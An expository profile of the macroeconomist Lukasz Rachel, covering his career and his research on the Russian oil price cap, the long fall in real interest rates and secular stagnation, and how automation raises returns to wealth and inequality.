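# Lukasz Rachel: career and research on interest rates, automation, inequality and the attention economy

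## Career from the Bank of England and LSE to UCL

Lukasz Rachel (Łukasz in Polish) is a macroeconomist at University College London (UCL). He worked at the Bank of England for thirteen years before becoming a full-time academic. Economists know him mainly for three positions. He and Lawrence Summers argue that private saving and investment would have pushed real interest rates even lower if government policy had not propped them up. He, Benjamin Moll and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation increases income inequality partly by raising the returns on wealth. He also argues that products people get in exchange for their attention, such as free apps, can slow innovation in the rest of the economy.

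He is an assistant professor at UCL and co-directs the UCL Policy Lab for economics. He also belongs to the Centre for Macroeconomics, a British research network, and became a research fellow at the Berlin research institute RFBerlin in October 2025. RFBerlin's profile page, *Lukasz Rachel*, lists all these posts. EconPapers' list of his publications, *Details about Lukasz Rachel*, still gave UCL as his workplace in September 2026.

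### From the Bank to the university

Rachel took all his degrees at the London School of Economics (LSE). He finished a BSc in economics with first-class honours in 2007 and a research master's with distinction, sponsored by the Bank of England, in 2008. He then joined the Bank. According to his academic job-market CV from late 2020, LSE's *Łukasz Rachel*, he was an economist in Monetary Analysis until 2012, a senior economist in the International Directorate until 2018, and then a senior research advisor in the Financial Stability Directorate. He left the Bank in 2021.

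His early work there was on UK productivity and inflation. In the International Directorate, he started as the expert on the United States, then moved to emerging markets and ended up researching the global economy, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) profile *Lukasz Rachel*. He contributed to a 2010 article in the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin* on how the financial crisis had affected supply, and to another in 2014 on how shocks from abroad had affected the UK.

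These are practical questions for a central bank. If a crisis has permanently damaged what the economy can produce, stimulating demand back to the old trend will cause inflation. If the interest rate that keeps the economy steady has drifted down, a rate that used to be normal is now too tight. In both cases the policymaker has to judge a normal level that nobody can observe, and Rachel kept returning to that difficulty. In 2015 he and Thomas Smith, a colleague at the Bank, asked whether low real interest rates were there to stay. He also worked with Jack Fisher to build indices of countries' vulnerability to financial shocks. The main practical obstacle was again that they had to know how much credit would be normal before they could say that a country had too much. Their answer held up under different views of the trend for most countries, but not for the United States and South Korea.

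He began his doctorate at LSE in September 2015, and the Bank sponsored him again for the first two years. His adviser was Ricardo Reis, a monetary economist, and his referees were Francesco Caselli and Moll, both LSE professors. He spent 2017–18 at Harvard as a visiting student on a Fulbright award. That year he and Summers took part in a conference on whether slow growth was the "new normal".

Sources disagree about when he finished. Rachel's CV has May 2019 as the thesis's completion date, while RePEc's *Lukasz Rachel*, an entry in a bibliographic database for economics, has 2021 for the degree. LSE's own record of the thesis, Rachel's *Essays in applied macroeconomics* (2019), supports the earlier year. (The later one may come from his move into academia, though that is a guess.)

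Two of the thesis's three chapters grew into work that Rachel became known for: the first, on free, attention-funded technologies, and the third, on interest rates, which he wrote with Summers. The second chapter is less familiar and models automation in an economy where workers can lose their jobs and cannot fully insure against it. Automation raises the wages of the wealthy by more than those of the poor, and the prospect of those wages gives people a reason to save. In the long run, automation also raises the risk of unemployment, so people save more as a precaution. Both kinds of saving push the interest rate down, which makes machines cheaper to finance and so speeds up automation. In his later paper with Moll and Restrepo, by contrast, automation pushes the return to wealth up.

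His main co-authors are Moll, Restrepo and Summers. Moll studies how inequality and the wider economy affect each other. Restrepo, an associate professor at Yale, works on automation and its effects on jobs, wages and growth, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Pascual Restrepo*. Summers was US Treasury secretary from 1999 to 2001 and later president of Harvard.

Rachel also wrote two papers on epidemics in 2020. In one, he shows that without any policy, people's own caution can flatten the curve of infections so strongly that they keep their distance too much. In the other, he argues that a lockdown that suppresses a virus very effectively makes a second wave possible because it leaves most people susceptible.

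After the Bank, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Louis A. Simpson Center for the Study of Macroeconomics, and he moved to UCL in 2022. ECGI's contributor page *Dr. Lukasz Rachel*, written while he was still at Princeton, announces the move.

### Sanctions and the price cap on Russian oil

In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, Rachel joined the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions, an expert advisory body. A paper the group published that year lists him as a member, still at Princeton. Michael McFaul, a Stanford professor and former US ambassador to Moscow, chaired the group with Andriy Yermak, then head of the Ukrainian president's office. It is known in Ukraine as the Yermak-McFaul Group and abroad as the Stanford Group, according to Euromaidan Press' *Meet the gray cardinals of anti-Russian sanctions* (2023). More than 100 experts work in it, according to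 the Kyiv School of Economics' page *Yermak-McFaul Group*.

The group pressed for several policies, including a cap on the price of Russian oil, which the G7 countries, the EU and Australia introduced in December 2022. Western firms could ship, insure or finance Russian seaborne crude only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. The cap was meant to cut Russia's income while keeping its oil on the world market. But many analysts expected Russia to pump less, and some warned that oil could reach $380 a barrel.

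In *A Theory of Price Caps on Non-Renewable Resources*, Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram (2023) worked out whether a cut would be in Russia's interest. The *American Economic Review* published the article in July 2026. All three disclose ties to the cap: Simon Johnson advised informally on it, Catherine Wolfram helped design it at the US Treasury, and Rachel's group had campaigned for it.

A country must choose when to sell its oil, since a barrel sold today cannot be sold later. In the textbook model, which Harold Hotelling published in 1931, the owner of an oil field can borrow and save freely and so cares only about the total value of the sales. The owner sells everything at once or nothing at all, unless the owner expects the price to rise at exactly the rate at which they discount the future. Real oil producers do not behave this way. Russia's output, for example, has hardly responded to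 large swings in the price.

Johnson and colleagues explain this by the state's finances. Suppose oil sells for 1 today and p next year, savings earn the rate s, and loans cost the rate b. If p lies between 1 + s and 1 + b, the state does best to spend its oil money as it comes in, without saving or borrowing. Oil in the ground is then a better store of value than savings abroad, and selling oil now is cheaper than borrowing. Sanctions widen that interval at both ends. The West froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which made the return on past saving negative, and foreign loans became unavailable. A government in this position wants steady revenue, which makes its oil supply unresponsive to the price.

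A cap changes the calculation in two ways. First, under a lasting cap the state can no longer expect years of very high prices, so oil in the ground is worth less, and a state with other income, such as taxes, extracts it faster. This effect depends on the other income, because without it, and with a constant price, the state in the model extracts the same fraction of its remaining reserves each year whatever the price is (1.5% with the paper's numbers).

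The second way is through market power. A large exporter normally holds some oil back to keep the price up. Once a cap binds, holding oil back no longer raises the price the exporter receives, so it loses that reason to limit sales. As Rachel put it in the American Economic Association's *The economics of sanctioning a petrostate* (2026), "the price cap is depriving the producer of its market power." So, contrary to what the worried analysts assumed, a cap that covers all sales should bring more oil to market and lower the world price, especially when the target is a large producer.

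All of that assumes a cap without leaks, but Russia evaded the real one extensively. It spent roughly $10 billion on a "shadow fleet" of tankers that don't use Western services, and the share of its oil exports outside the cap rose from 20% in April 2022 to 67% in August 2024. Enforcement was also weak. Johnson and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 95% of Russia's seaborne crude sold above $60 in the last quarter of 2023.

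Leaks in the price cap restore Russia's market power. In the paper's main example, the shadow fleet can carry about a third of normal output. When the world price is between $60 and $120, Russia still pumps more than it would without a cap. Above $150, it exports only what the shadow fleet can carry, which pushes the world price higher. This usually costs Russia money at first, and it gains only because it can later sell the oil it held back. A government at war may not be willing to wait. A leak of this size also reduces the cap's harm to Russia by about two-thirds.

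Policymakers setting a leaky cap must weigh damage to Russia against the risk of an oil shock (a price above $120 in the paper). With a leak of one-sixth of normal output, a cautious policymaker in the model chooses a cap of $55 and an aggressive one chooses $20. As the leak grows, both eventually choose $100. A low cap therefore makes sense only after enforcement has improved.

The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. Russian exports held steady after December 2022, as the model implies, but they would also have held steady if the cap had barely constrained prices. The paper's statistical test concerns a different part of the argument, the idea that financial trouble makes supply rigid. Around 53 OPEC announcements between 1984 and 2017, countries that more often had high public debt adjusted their oil output less in response to the news. This correlation fits the idea, but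 it relies on a rough measure of financial trouble and a sample that includes Israel and Lithuania, and it does not test the effect of a cap.

In 2025 the EU began setting the cap at 15% below the average market price, and by 2026 it stood at $44.10. Then the closure of the Strait of Hormuz drove the price of Urals, Russia's main export crude, from $58 in February to $87 by June, as Brussels Signal (2026) reported. The formula would have raised the cap to $58 in July, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). The EU instead froze it at $44.10 until July 2027, as described in White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). Taken literally, the model implies that the EU should not keep the cap this low in a tight market unless the leaks have shrunk a good deal.

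Russia's revenues don't clearly show whether the cap still hurts the country. An unnamed European source told Agence Europe that the cap had cut revenues by 30% in 2025 and by a further 10% in early 2026, but world oil prices also fell in 2025. Wickenden (2026) calculated in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that by October 2026 Russia was earning €754 million a day from fossil fuels, the most since December 2022. The Hormuz closure had raised prices for every exporter, so we cannot infer from that figure what Russia would have earned without a cap.

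### Interest rates, income shares and calibrated models

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond pays 5% and people expect prices to rise by 3%, its real rate is 2%. Economists measure changes in interest rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a fall of 450 basis points is a fall of 4.5 percentage points.

The neutral real rate is the real interest rate at which saving and investment balance at full employment with stable inflation. When households want to save more or firms want to invest less, the neutral rate has to fall to restore the balance. A central bank slows the economy by keeping the actual rate above neutral and stimulates it by keeping the actual rate below neutral. Economists can't observe the neutral rate directly, so they infer it from how the economy behaves or from a model, and their estimates differ widely.

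The labour share and the capital share are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. The capital share can be measured before depreciation (gross) or after it (net). If an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40, the gross capital share is 40%. If 10 of the owners' 40 only replaces worn-out machines and buildings, the net capital share is 30 out of 90, or a third. The gross and net shares can move differently over time, for instance when firms switch to equipment that wears out faster.

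Most of Rachel's numbers come from calibrated models. Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces selected facts, then using it to make other predictions. In the price-cap paper, for example, Johnson and colleagues took Russia's extraction cost, $19 a barrel, from an outside estimate and fitted the swings in the oil price to data going back to 1973. They chose a discount rate of 3% to keep annual extraction in the model between 1% and 3% of reserves, so matching that range is not evidence for the model. The unresponsive supply is better evidence, because they did not choose the parameters to produce it.

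A calibrated model can show that an argument is consistent and how large an effect would be if the assumptions held, but not that the effect took place or that nothing outside the model caused the same facts. Its results can also depend a good deal on parameters that the data determine only loosely. In the price-cap paper, one of these is how strongly oil demand responds to price. The paper uses an elasticity of 0.25, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.25%, while a survey of short-run estimates that it cites puts the figure between 0.07 and 0.14. It uses a higher number because many of the older estimates probably suffer from a statistical bias. With a lower number, Russia would have more power over the price, and both the benefits of a tight cap and the dangers of a leaky one would grow.

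## Why real interest rates fell

By 2015, long-term real interest rates around the world were about 450 basis points lower than in the 1980s. Rachel, in work first with Thomas Smith and then with Lawrence Summers, argues that most of the fall happened because people gradually wanted to save more, and firms and governments wanted to invest less. Other economists blamed the 2008 financial crisis or central banks. Rates pushed down by a crisis should recover as it fades, but ageing and inequality can keep them low for decades.

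### The saving-investment diagram

Rachel's work with Smith is based on a simple diagram with the real interest rate on the vertical axis and saving and investment, as shares of GDP, on the horizontal axis. The saving line slopes upwards because a higher rate rewards saving, and the investment line slopes downwards because a higher rate makes investment more expensive. The world as a whole can't lend to anyone else, so its saving has to equal its investment, and the neutral rate is where the lines cross. Rachel's work with Summers uses other methods but keeps the idea that the interest rate moves to balance desired saving and investment.

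A greater desire to save moves the saving line right, which lowers the interest rate. Actual saving and investment rise, but by less than the increase in saving people first wanted, because the lower rate discourages some of it. If the desire to invest weakens instead, the investment line moves left, and the rate, saving and investment all fall.

The real interest rate fell a long way while world saving and investment hardly changed as shares of GDP. In *Are Low Real Interest Rates Here to Stay?*, Rachel and Smith (2017) infer that the saving line moved right and the investment line moved left, so their effects on quantities cancelled out. Alternatively, one of the lines could be almost vertical, meaning that people save or invest about the same amount whatever the rate. Rachel and Smith think this is unlikely because other studies find that interest rates do change behaviour, and because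 small shifts would then have made rates vary much more than they did.

The evidence on the slopes of the saving and investment curves is poor. For saving, Rachel and Smith use an elasticity of 0.5, the average of ten old estimates that range from 0 to 1.8. For investment, they use −0.7. With these elasticities, extra desired saving worth 1% of world GDP lowers the real rate by a little over 20 basis points.

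### Accounting for 400 of the 450 basis points

| Driver | Effect on the real rate (basis points) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Slower expected growth | −100 | A forecast that world growth will slow by 1 percentage point |
| Demographics | −90 | Fall in dependants from 50% to 42% of world population; across countries, one point fewer goes with about half a point more saving |
| Inequality | −45 | Rise of 7 points in the richest fifth's share of US income, combined with saving rates by income group |
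| Emerging-market saving | −25 | Rise of about 1% of world GDP in the surpluses of Asian economies and oil exporters after 1998 |
| Cheaper capital goods | −50 | A 30% fall in their relative price, run through a model by Gregory Thwaites |
| Lower public investment | −20 | Fall of about 1% of world GDP between 1980 and 2007 |
| Wider spread between the return on capital and the safe rate | −70 | Rise in the spread of about 100 basis points |

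People of working age save the most, so a world with fewer children per adult saves more. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, so inequality also raises saving. Most studies find that when machines became cheaper, firms didn't buy enough extra ones to make up for the lower price, so they spent less overall. The spread matters because firms look at the return on capital when they invest, and that return fell by less than the safe rate.

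The estimate for growth is the least direct. World growth was steady at 3–4% a year before 2008, so it can't explain the fall in rates before then. But Rachel and Smith think the crisis made investors expect a slowdown, half from a slower-growing workforce and half from weaker productivity growth in the most advanced economies. In standard theory, a productivity slowdown lowers the interest rate by one to two times the size of the slowdown. The effect of slower workforce growth is less certain, and they allow for anything from zero to one times the size of that slowdown. Together, these ranges give a fall of 50–150 basis points, and they use the midpoint of 100.

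About 50 basis points of the fall remain unexplained. They may reflect the after-effects of the crisis, central banks' bond purchases or trends missing from the analysis.

I would not put much weight on any single row. The inequality figure, for example, applies American data to the whole world. The total is also uncertain. Rachel and Smith describe their estimate of about 300 basis points from everything except growth as broadly robust to the choice of slopes, but in their own tests it ranges from 200 with flatter lines to 420 with steeper ones. Even 200 basis points is large, so slow-moving trends could plausibly have caused much of the fall.

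They expected the global neutral rate to settle at around 1%. Ageing would eventually push it up, since retired people spend a lot, especially on health care. Over the next twenty years, this would reverse about half of the fall that demographics had caused in the previous twenty. But slower growth, cheaper capital goods and rising inequality would roughly offset that rise. With 2% inflation, a neutral real rate of 1% means a normal policy rate of only 3%, which leaves central banks little room to cut in a recession. They thought a technological boom, perhaps from artificial intelligence and robotics, was a substantial reason rates might turn out higher.

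### The neutral rate without government support

Summers was interested in low rates because of secular stagnation, an idea he had revived in a 2013 speech at the International Monetary Fund. The Harvard economist Alvin Hansen had used the term in the late 1930s, when he warned that slower population growth and a lack of investment opportunities would leave the United States with too much saving and too little demand. The Second World War and the baby boom proved Hansen wrong, but Summers (2016), in *Secular stagnation and monetary policy*, thought he might have been early.

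Rachel and Summers (2019), in *On Secular Stagnation in the Industrialized World*, treat the advanced economies as one country. Most estimates of the neutral rate are for single countries and ignore trade. But a country with a large trade surplus can reach full employment even when its own people spend too little, because foreigners buy the rest. Its neutral rate then depends on the surplus as well as on its own saving and investment. This problem nearly disappears for the advanced economies together, because their combined current account moved by less than 1.5% of GDP in forty years. It also drifted towards surplus, whereas we would expect a drift towards deficit if an inflow of foreign saving had pushed their rates down.

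Rachel and Summers then estimate the neutral rate with a method that Thomas Laubach and John Williams published in 2003. It treats the neutral rate as the sum of trend growth and a catch-all term, both of which drift over time. If rates fall without lifting output above its potential or raising inflation, the estimated neutral rate falls too. With data for 1971–2017, they find a fall of about 320 basis points, to roughly 0.5%. The average standard error is 312 basis points, almost as large as the fall. To support the estimate, they rely on a similar fall in yields on inflation-linked bonds.

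Their most original claim is that interest rates would have fallen further without government policy. Since the early 1970s, public debt in the advanced economies had risen from about 20% to 70% of GDP, spending on public pensions from 4% to 7%, and public health spending on the old from 2% to 5%. These increases should all have raised rates. Averaging earlier studies, they find that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises rates by about 3.5 basis points, so the extra debt alone should have added some 175 basis points. Pensions should have added another 50–100, because people who expect a pension save less for old age.

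Two calibrated models give a second estimate:

- In the life-cycle model, workers save for retirement and retired people run down their savings. People don't live for ever, so they expect later generations to repay part of today's public debt and feel free to spend more. Pensions and health care also move money from workers to retired people, who spend about twice as much of each extra dollar. Together, these policies raised the neutral rate by about 320 basis points by 2017.
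- In the precautionary model, people can't insure against losing income, so they hold savings as a buffer. More government bonds give them more to hold, which lowers the price of bonds and raises the interest rate. This added about 40 basis points.

The neutral rate fell by 320 basis points even though policy raised it by about 360. Without policy, it would have fallen by nearly 700 basis points, which is the fall in what Rachel and Summers call the "private sector" neutral rate. As a check, they put slower productivity growth, demographic change and inequality into the same models and get a fall of 550, which leaves more than 100 unexplained. Slower productivity growth is the largest factor, at 180 basis points, but they warn that its link to interest rates is weak in practice.

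Rachel and Summers conclude that normal interest rates combined with balanced budgets would cause a recession, so governments must accept larger deficits, accept real rates near or below zero, or find ways to raise investment and reduce saving. They also point out that the deficits needed to keep the neutral rate positive may not be sustainable. In *Responding to some of the critiques of our paper on secular stagnation*, Summers (2019) preferred borrowing for public investment to measures like the 2017 US tax cut, which he thought did little for demand.

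### Rival explanations

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, blamed low rates on a "debt supercycle". He argued that people and firms had borrowed too much, and that rates would stay low while they repaid their debts. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read Pre-Liftoff Lollapalooza* contrasts this view with Rachel and Smith's. Debt probably held rates down after 2008, but rates had been falling since the 1980s, so debt can't fully explain the decline.

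Another view, associated with the Bank for International Settlements, is that central banks' monetary policy kept rates low. Rachel and Smith reply that overly loose policy would have made demand and inflation surge, but both were weak. They accept that the US Federal Reserve's fight against inflation caused the peak of around 6% in the early 1980s, so they measure the fall from the decade's average. Their reply is weaker against the worry that loose policy raises asset prices and debt instead of consumer prices, and they left such financial trends for later research.

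Longer-run data also cast doubt on the 180 basis points that Rachel and Summers's model attributes to productivity. At the conference where they presented their paper, Giorgio Primiceri cited work by Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, who found in data going back to 1880 that productivity growth and the neutral rate moved together only after 1970. Summers didn't find this surprising or important.

Arvind Krishnamurthy, a Stanford economist and one of the paper's two official discussants, made the strongest challenge, arguing that much of the fall was specific to safe assets. If investors had come to accept lower returns on all assets, share prices should have risen sharply relative to profits. But the price-earnings ratio of large US companies fell from an average of 21 before the crisis to 17.6 after it. From this he calculated that the expected return on shares had fallen by only 0.9 percentage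 points, while the yield on inflation-linked government bonds fell by 2.6. Growing demand for safe assets would explain the difference.

Rachel and Summers pointed out that a single common trend accounts for 94% of the variation in real returns on US government bonds, corporate bonds and shares. This shows that returns moved together, but not that they all fell by the same amount. Summers also replied, more convincingly, that Krishnamurthy's starting period includes the dot-com bubble, when share prices were unusually high, and that this exaggerates the later rise in the reward for holding shares. He thought, too, that a rise in that reward should lower the safe rate by only about half as much. Krishnamurthy agreed that low safe rates give governments more room to borrow, so his objection matters more for explaining why rates fell than for the policy advice.

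Others questioned how far deficits can help. Robert Hall noted that the wealthy do much of the saving and often leave their money to their children. Such families might respond to public debt by saving more to cover future taxes, which would cancel its effect on interest rates. Summers doubted that households plan so carefully. Gauti Eggertsson, the other discussant, accepted that permanently low rates were plausible but stressed how sensitive the models were to their assumptions. In his own model of the US economy, raising the neutral rate from −1.5% to 1% requires additional public debt of more than 215% of GDP. He also cited Vaishali Garga's finding that very high debt can lower the neutral rate further if people save more now because they fear that rates will return to normal and set off a fiscal crisis.

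Some commentators thought central banks could still end the stagnation. Martin Sandbu of the *Financial Times* wrote that it might be "only as secular as macroeconomic policy timidity", as Bruegel's *Secular stagnation and the future of economic stabilisation* reports. Summers doubted that rates well below zero would help much. He thought they could damage banks and encourage bubbles, and that the cost of borrowing was no longer holding back investment.

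### The forecast after 2021

In March 2019, Summers wrote that markets expected inflation to stay below target for decades. But inflation surged after the pandemic began, and central banks raised rates. Long-term real rates often rose by as much as short-term ones, which suggests that investors didn't see the increase as temporary. Summers seems to have changed his mind too, judging by the Slow Boring headline *Larry Summers isn’t worried about secular stagnation anymore*.

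Rachel still thinks that the neutral rate is low, but he is less sure that it will stay there. Rachel (2025), in _What Next for r*?_, uses a new model of the advanced economies to estimate the neutral rate, or r*. He puts it at about 0.6% in 2025, within a range of 0–1.2%, and expects it to drift down slightly if nothing new happens. He thinks bond yields had fallen further than the neutral rate before the pandemic, so perhaps half of their recent rise was a correction. But yields are now above his estimate, which he takes as a sign that the neutral rate may be higher than his model implies.

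In the new model, unlike the 2019 ones, people don't foresee the whole path of future changes. Each change surprises them, which makes the neutral rate fall faster. Rachel also now counts the rising reward for taking risk among the causes of the decline, and finds that it lowers the safe rate almost one for one. This brings his view closer to Krishnamurthy's.

He then asks what could push the rate back up. An AI boom and a lasting fear of inflation have the largest effects, each adding about 1 percentage point. The fear of inflation raises the rate quickly, while AI raises it over several years as growth picks up. He also considers other factors, including deglobalisation, rearmament and debt-funded social security. Several of these would have to happen together to return real rates to their pre-2008 levels.

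His estimate fits the old forecast of 1%, but is weak confirmation because it comes from his own model and covers only the advanced economies. Other researchers broadly agree that the rate is still low by historical standards. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑Pandemic Global R* (2026), a New York Fed post that grew out of a discussion of Rachel's paper, estimates that the global neutral rate has risen since the pandemic but remains well below its level before the 1990s. The estimate is based on common trends in bond yields and inflation, so a long enough period of high yields would raise it, whatever the cause of those yields.

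There is less agreement on the causes. In *Global R*, Harrison, Cesa-Bianchi and Sajedi (2023) found a fall of about 3 percentage points since the mid-1970s and attributed it to slower productivity growth and longer lives. Their model doesn't include inequality or the spread, which together account for more than a quarter of the fall that Rachel and Smith explain. Federal Reserve policymakers also disagree about whether current forces are pushing the neutral rate up or down (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). One official warned that large deficits would raise it, while Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, argued that tariffs and other recent fiscal policies were pushing it strongly down. Policymakers are also debating how AI will affect it.

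## How automation raises inequality through returns to wealth

In the roughly forty years after 1980, the US economy grew by about 2% a year, but incomes in the lower half of the population stagnated while those of the top 1% tripled. Economists who attribute this to technology usually look at wages, since computers and robots replaced some workers and made others more valuable. But many of the richest people get much of their income from capital. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue that automation also raises the return on what the rich own, so workers get less of the gain.

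### The case that workers gain

Caselli and Manning (2017) take the opposing view in *Robot Arithmetic*. They show that new technology raises the average wage if markets are competitive, the interest rate stays constant and machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. When an invention makes capital more profitable, people build more of it until the extra profit disappears. The number of workers can't expand like this, so in the long run the whole gain goes to wages. Some groups of workers may still lose, but a government could compensate them by taxing the winners.

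The result is older than their paper. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who also noted that it depends on a constant interest rate. Caselli and Manning accepted that wages could fall if technology pushed the interest rate up, but saw no clear reason why it would. In most standard models, the long-run rate depends on economic growth and on people's patience, which new machines don't reduce.

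Moll replied in a comment under the Digitopoly post that the result did not hold in his new project with Rachel and Restrepo, because in their model people supply more capital only if they earn a higher return on it.

### How automation raises the return

In the model, workers with different skills perform different tasks, and automation lets capital take over some of those tasks. Firms then want more capital relative to labour. In a representative-household model, the household would supply it by saving more until the return fell back to its original level.

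Moll and colleagues prevent this with dissipation shocks, in which a randomly chosen household consumes all its wealth and starts again with only its wages. The shocks stand for events such as a death, an heir who spends the family fortune or a business whose product becomes obsolete. In the calibration, they hit 4.5% of households a year, so a fortune lasts about 22 years on average.

Everyone in this economy has at some point owned nothing, so all its capital comes from people who saved out of their wages and reinvested the proceeds. For the economy to hold more capital relative to wages, fortunes have to grow faster between shocks. But people only save that much if the return is higher. The long-run supply of capital therefore slopes upwards, and when automation raises demand, the return rises for good:

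r* = ρ + pσα_net

- r* is the long-run return to wealth.
- ρ is the discount rate, which measures how heavily households discount the future.
- p is the yearly rate at which dissipation shocks arrive.
- σ measures how much households dislike uneven spending over time. With a higher σ, they need a larger reward to put off spending.
- α_net is the net capital share.

The second term, pσα_net, is the return gap in an economy without growth. It disappears when p is zero, which gives the representative-household case.

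The model also gives a simple result for inequality. Between shocks, a household's wealth (counting the value of its future wages) grows at a yearly rate of (r* − ρ)/σ. The tail index is this growth rate divided by p, because inequality is higher when fortunes grow quickly and rarely disappear. Substituting the formula for r*, p and σ cancel:

tail index = α_net

Automation raises the index of inequality at the top of the distribution by exactly as much as it raises the net capital share. Within any group at the very top, such as the richest 1%, the richest tenth gets about 22% of the group's income when the index is 0.345 and 27% when it is 0.428.

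Wages can fall because workers and capital owners share the gains from higher productivity. To a close approximation, the percentage gain in productivity equals the labour share times the percentage rise in wages, plus the capital share times the percentage rise in the cost of using capital. In the representative-household model, the cost of capital doesn't change in the long run, so workers receive the whole gain. If dissipation shocks are frequent enough, capital owners receive more than the whole gain and the average wage falls.

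As an illustration, suppose capital does not depreciate, so the gross and net capital shares are equal. Let ρ = 4%, p = 4.5% and σ = 2, and suppose automation raises the capital share from 0.345 to 0.428.

| | Before automation | After automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to wealth, with dissipation shocks | 7.1% | 7.9% | +0.75 points |
| Capital-output ratio, with dissipation shocks | 4.9 | 5.5 | +12% |
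| Return to wealth, p = 0 | 4% | 4% | None |
| Capital-output ratio, p = 0 | 8.6 | 10.7 | +24% |

If automation also raises productivity by 2.5%, roughly what Moll and colleagues assume, the average wage rises by about 4% when p = 0. With dissipation shocks, the return rises by about a tenth, which more than offsets the productivity gain, and the average wage falls by 1–2%.

This differs from an older argument, made by James Meade in 1964 and more recently by Thomas Piketty, that a higher capital share raises inequality because capital income is distributed more unequally than wages. Moll and colleagues calculate that this effect is small. In 1980, the top 1% of Americans received about 15% of capital income and 8% of labour income, so moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would have raised their share of all income by only 0.07 points. Their actual share rose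 from 10% to 20% by 2012. In *Uneven Growth*, most of the increase in inequality comes from capital ownership becoming more concentrated.

### The United States from 1980 to 2014

The simple model makes top incomes far too equal. Its tail index equals the net capital share, which was about 0.2, while US estimates are around 0.7. Moll and colleagues therefore add economic growth and two kinds of asset, risky business capital and safe bonds, for the calibration. Only a small group of investors can own business capital, and some of them earn high returns for years by luck, which produces much larger fortunes.

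They divide workers into 100 groups by wage and assume that automation affected each group according to how much of its pay came from routine jobs. They set the total amount of automation so that it explains the whole rise in the gross capital share, from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014. Following studies of industrial robots, they assume that doing an automated task with labour would cost 30% more than doing it with capital. They also fit the model to the 1980 tail index of 0.54, but the index's later rise is a prediction.

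Comparing the long run before and after this automation, they find that:

- Real wages fall by 10% at the 25th percentile of the wage distribution and rise by 7% at the 95th. Everyone below the 80th percentile loses, and the average barely changes.
- Total incomes fall by 5–10% in the lower half of the income distribution. They rise by about 20% for people between the top 1% and the top 0.5%, and by 55% for the top 0.1%.
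- The tail index rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which is some 70–75% of the observed increase. Faster accumulation takes it to 0.63, and the rest comes from investors putting more of their money into risky capital.

In the representative-household version, the same automation raises incomes by 10–18% across the whole distribution. The large differences between the two versions come from automation that raises productivity by only 2–2.5% in total, about a tenth of US productivity growth over the period.

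The results depend heavily on how much more capital people supply when returns rise. Moll and colleagues set the parameter p so that a one-percentage-point rise in the return eventually increases the capital stock by about 50%. They consider this conservative because much of the evidence suggests a weaker response, which would raise returns further and lower wages more.

Their model also helps with a puzzle about investment. If machines replaced so many workers, we might expect capital to rise a lot relative to output. If the return on capital were constant, the ratio would have to rise by about 25% to explain the higher capital share. In their model it rises by 15%, because part of the higher capital share comes from higher returns. They find that 15% is well within the range in the data.

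### Falling safe rates and rising returns to wealth

*Uneven Growth* requires higher returns, which can be consistent with the long fall in real interest rates that Rachel and Summers documented. The rates that fell were mainly safe rates, and wealthy investors hold much of their money in businesses.

Many wealthy people also borrow, directly or through the firms they own. Moll and colleagues estimate that at the top of the distribution, each dollar of people's own wealth supports about $1.30 of business capital. Suppose an investor with $100 borrows $30 at a safe rate of 3% and invests $130 in a business that returns 7%. She earns $8.20 after interest. If the safe rate falls to 1%, she earns $8.80. A lower safe rate raises her income as long as the return on the business doesn't fall too.

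Rachel and his co-authors estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5–2 percentage points since the 1980s. They base this on investors' holdings and borrowing, and on changes in the returns to different assets. The US safe rate fell by 3 points between 1960 and 2020, while three measures of the return on business capital rose by 1–2 points between 1970 and 2020. In their model, automation widens the gap between the return on capital and the safe rate and raises the safe rate only slightly, so other forces can still push the safe rate down.

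In a growing economy, inequality depends on how fast fortunes grow compared with everyone else's income. The return gap is then the return to investors' wealth minus (ρ + σg), where g is the growth rate. This is a more general version of Piketty's r − g, the gap between the return on capital and economic growth, but here technology helps to determine the return. Moll and colleagues estimate that the gap has risen by 1.5–3.5 percentage points since the 1980s. An earlier version, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, gave 0.7–2 points for 1980–2007. Some of the increase comes from slower growth, which automation does not cause in the model. In the calibration, automation raises the gap by 1.2 points.

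The evidence for higher returns is also weaker than the evidence for lower safe rates. The three measures divide profits by the replacement cost of the capital, but investors pay the market price for shares. When share prices rise faster than replacement costs, new buyers earn less than these measures suggest. That fits Krishnamurthy's finding that the expected return on shares had fallen. Moll and colleagues respond to this kind of concern with other measures of the return on shares. Most of these were stable or rising, although dividends have fallen relative to share prices since the 1980s. I think the returns that investors actually received are the better guide to who became rich after 1980, but a weaker guide to whether inequality will keep rising.

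### How well the argument holds up

The calibration assigns the entire fall in the labour share to automation. Other economists attribute part of it to rising markups, the margins firms charge over their costs. Matthew Rognlie has argued that much of the measured rise in the capital share reflects markups and housing. Moll and colleagues accept that automation wasn't the only cause and describe their exercise as working out what would follow if it had been. They also show that higher markups or lower capital taxes would raise returns and top inequality in the same way if they increased capital's after-tax share by the same amount.

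This protects their account of the top of the distribution, but it also means we can't use rising top incomes to measure how much automation took place. The results for wages depend more on automation itself, because a general rise in markups wouldn't affect workers in routine jobs more than others.

The model also raises inequality too slowly. The 70–75% figure compares the model's eventual rise in the tail index with a rise that took the United States only about three decades. A 2016 paper by Moll, Xavier Gabaix and others showed that models of this type can't produce such rapid changes unless some people persistently earn higher returns than others or returns rise with wealth. There is evidence for both, but Moll and colleagues leave these possibilities to future work, so their result doesn't mean that automation caused three-quarters of the increase by 2012.

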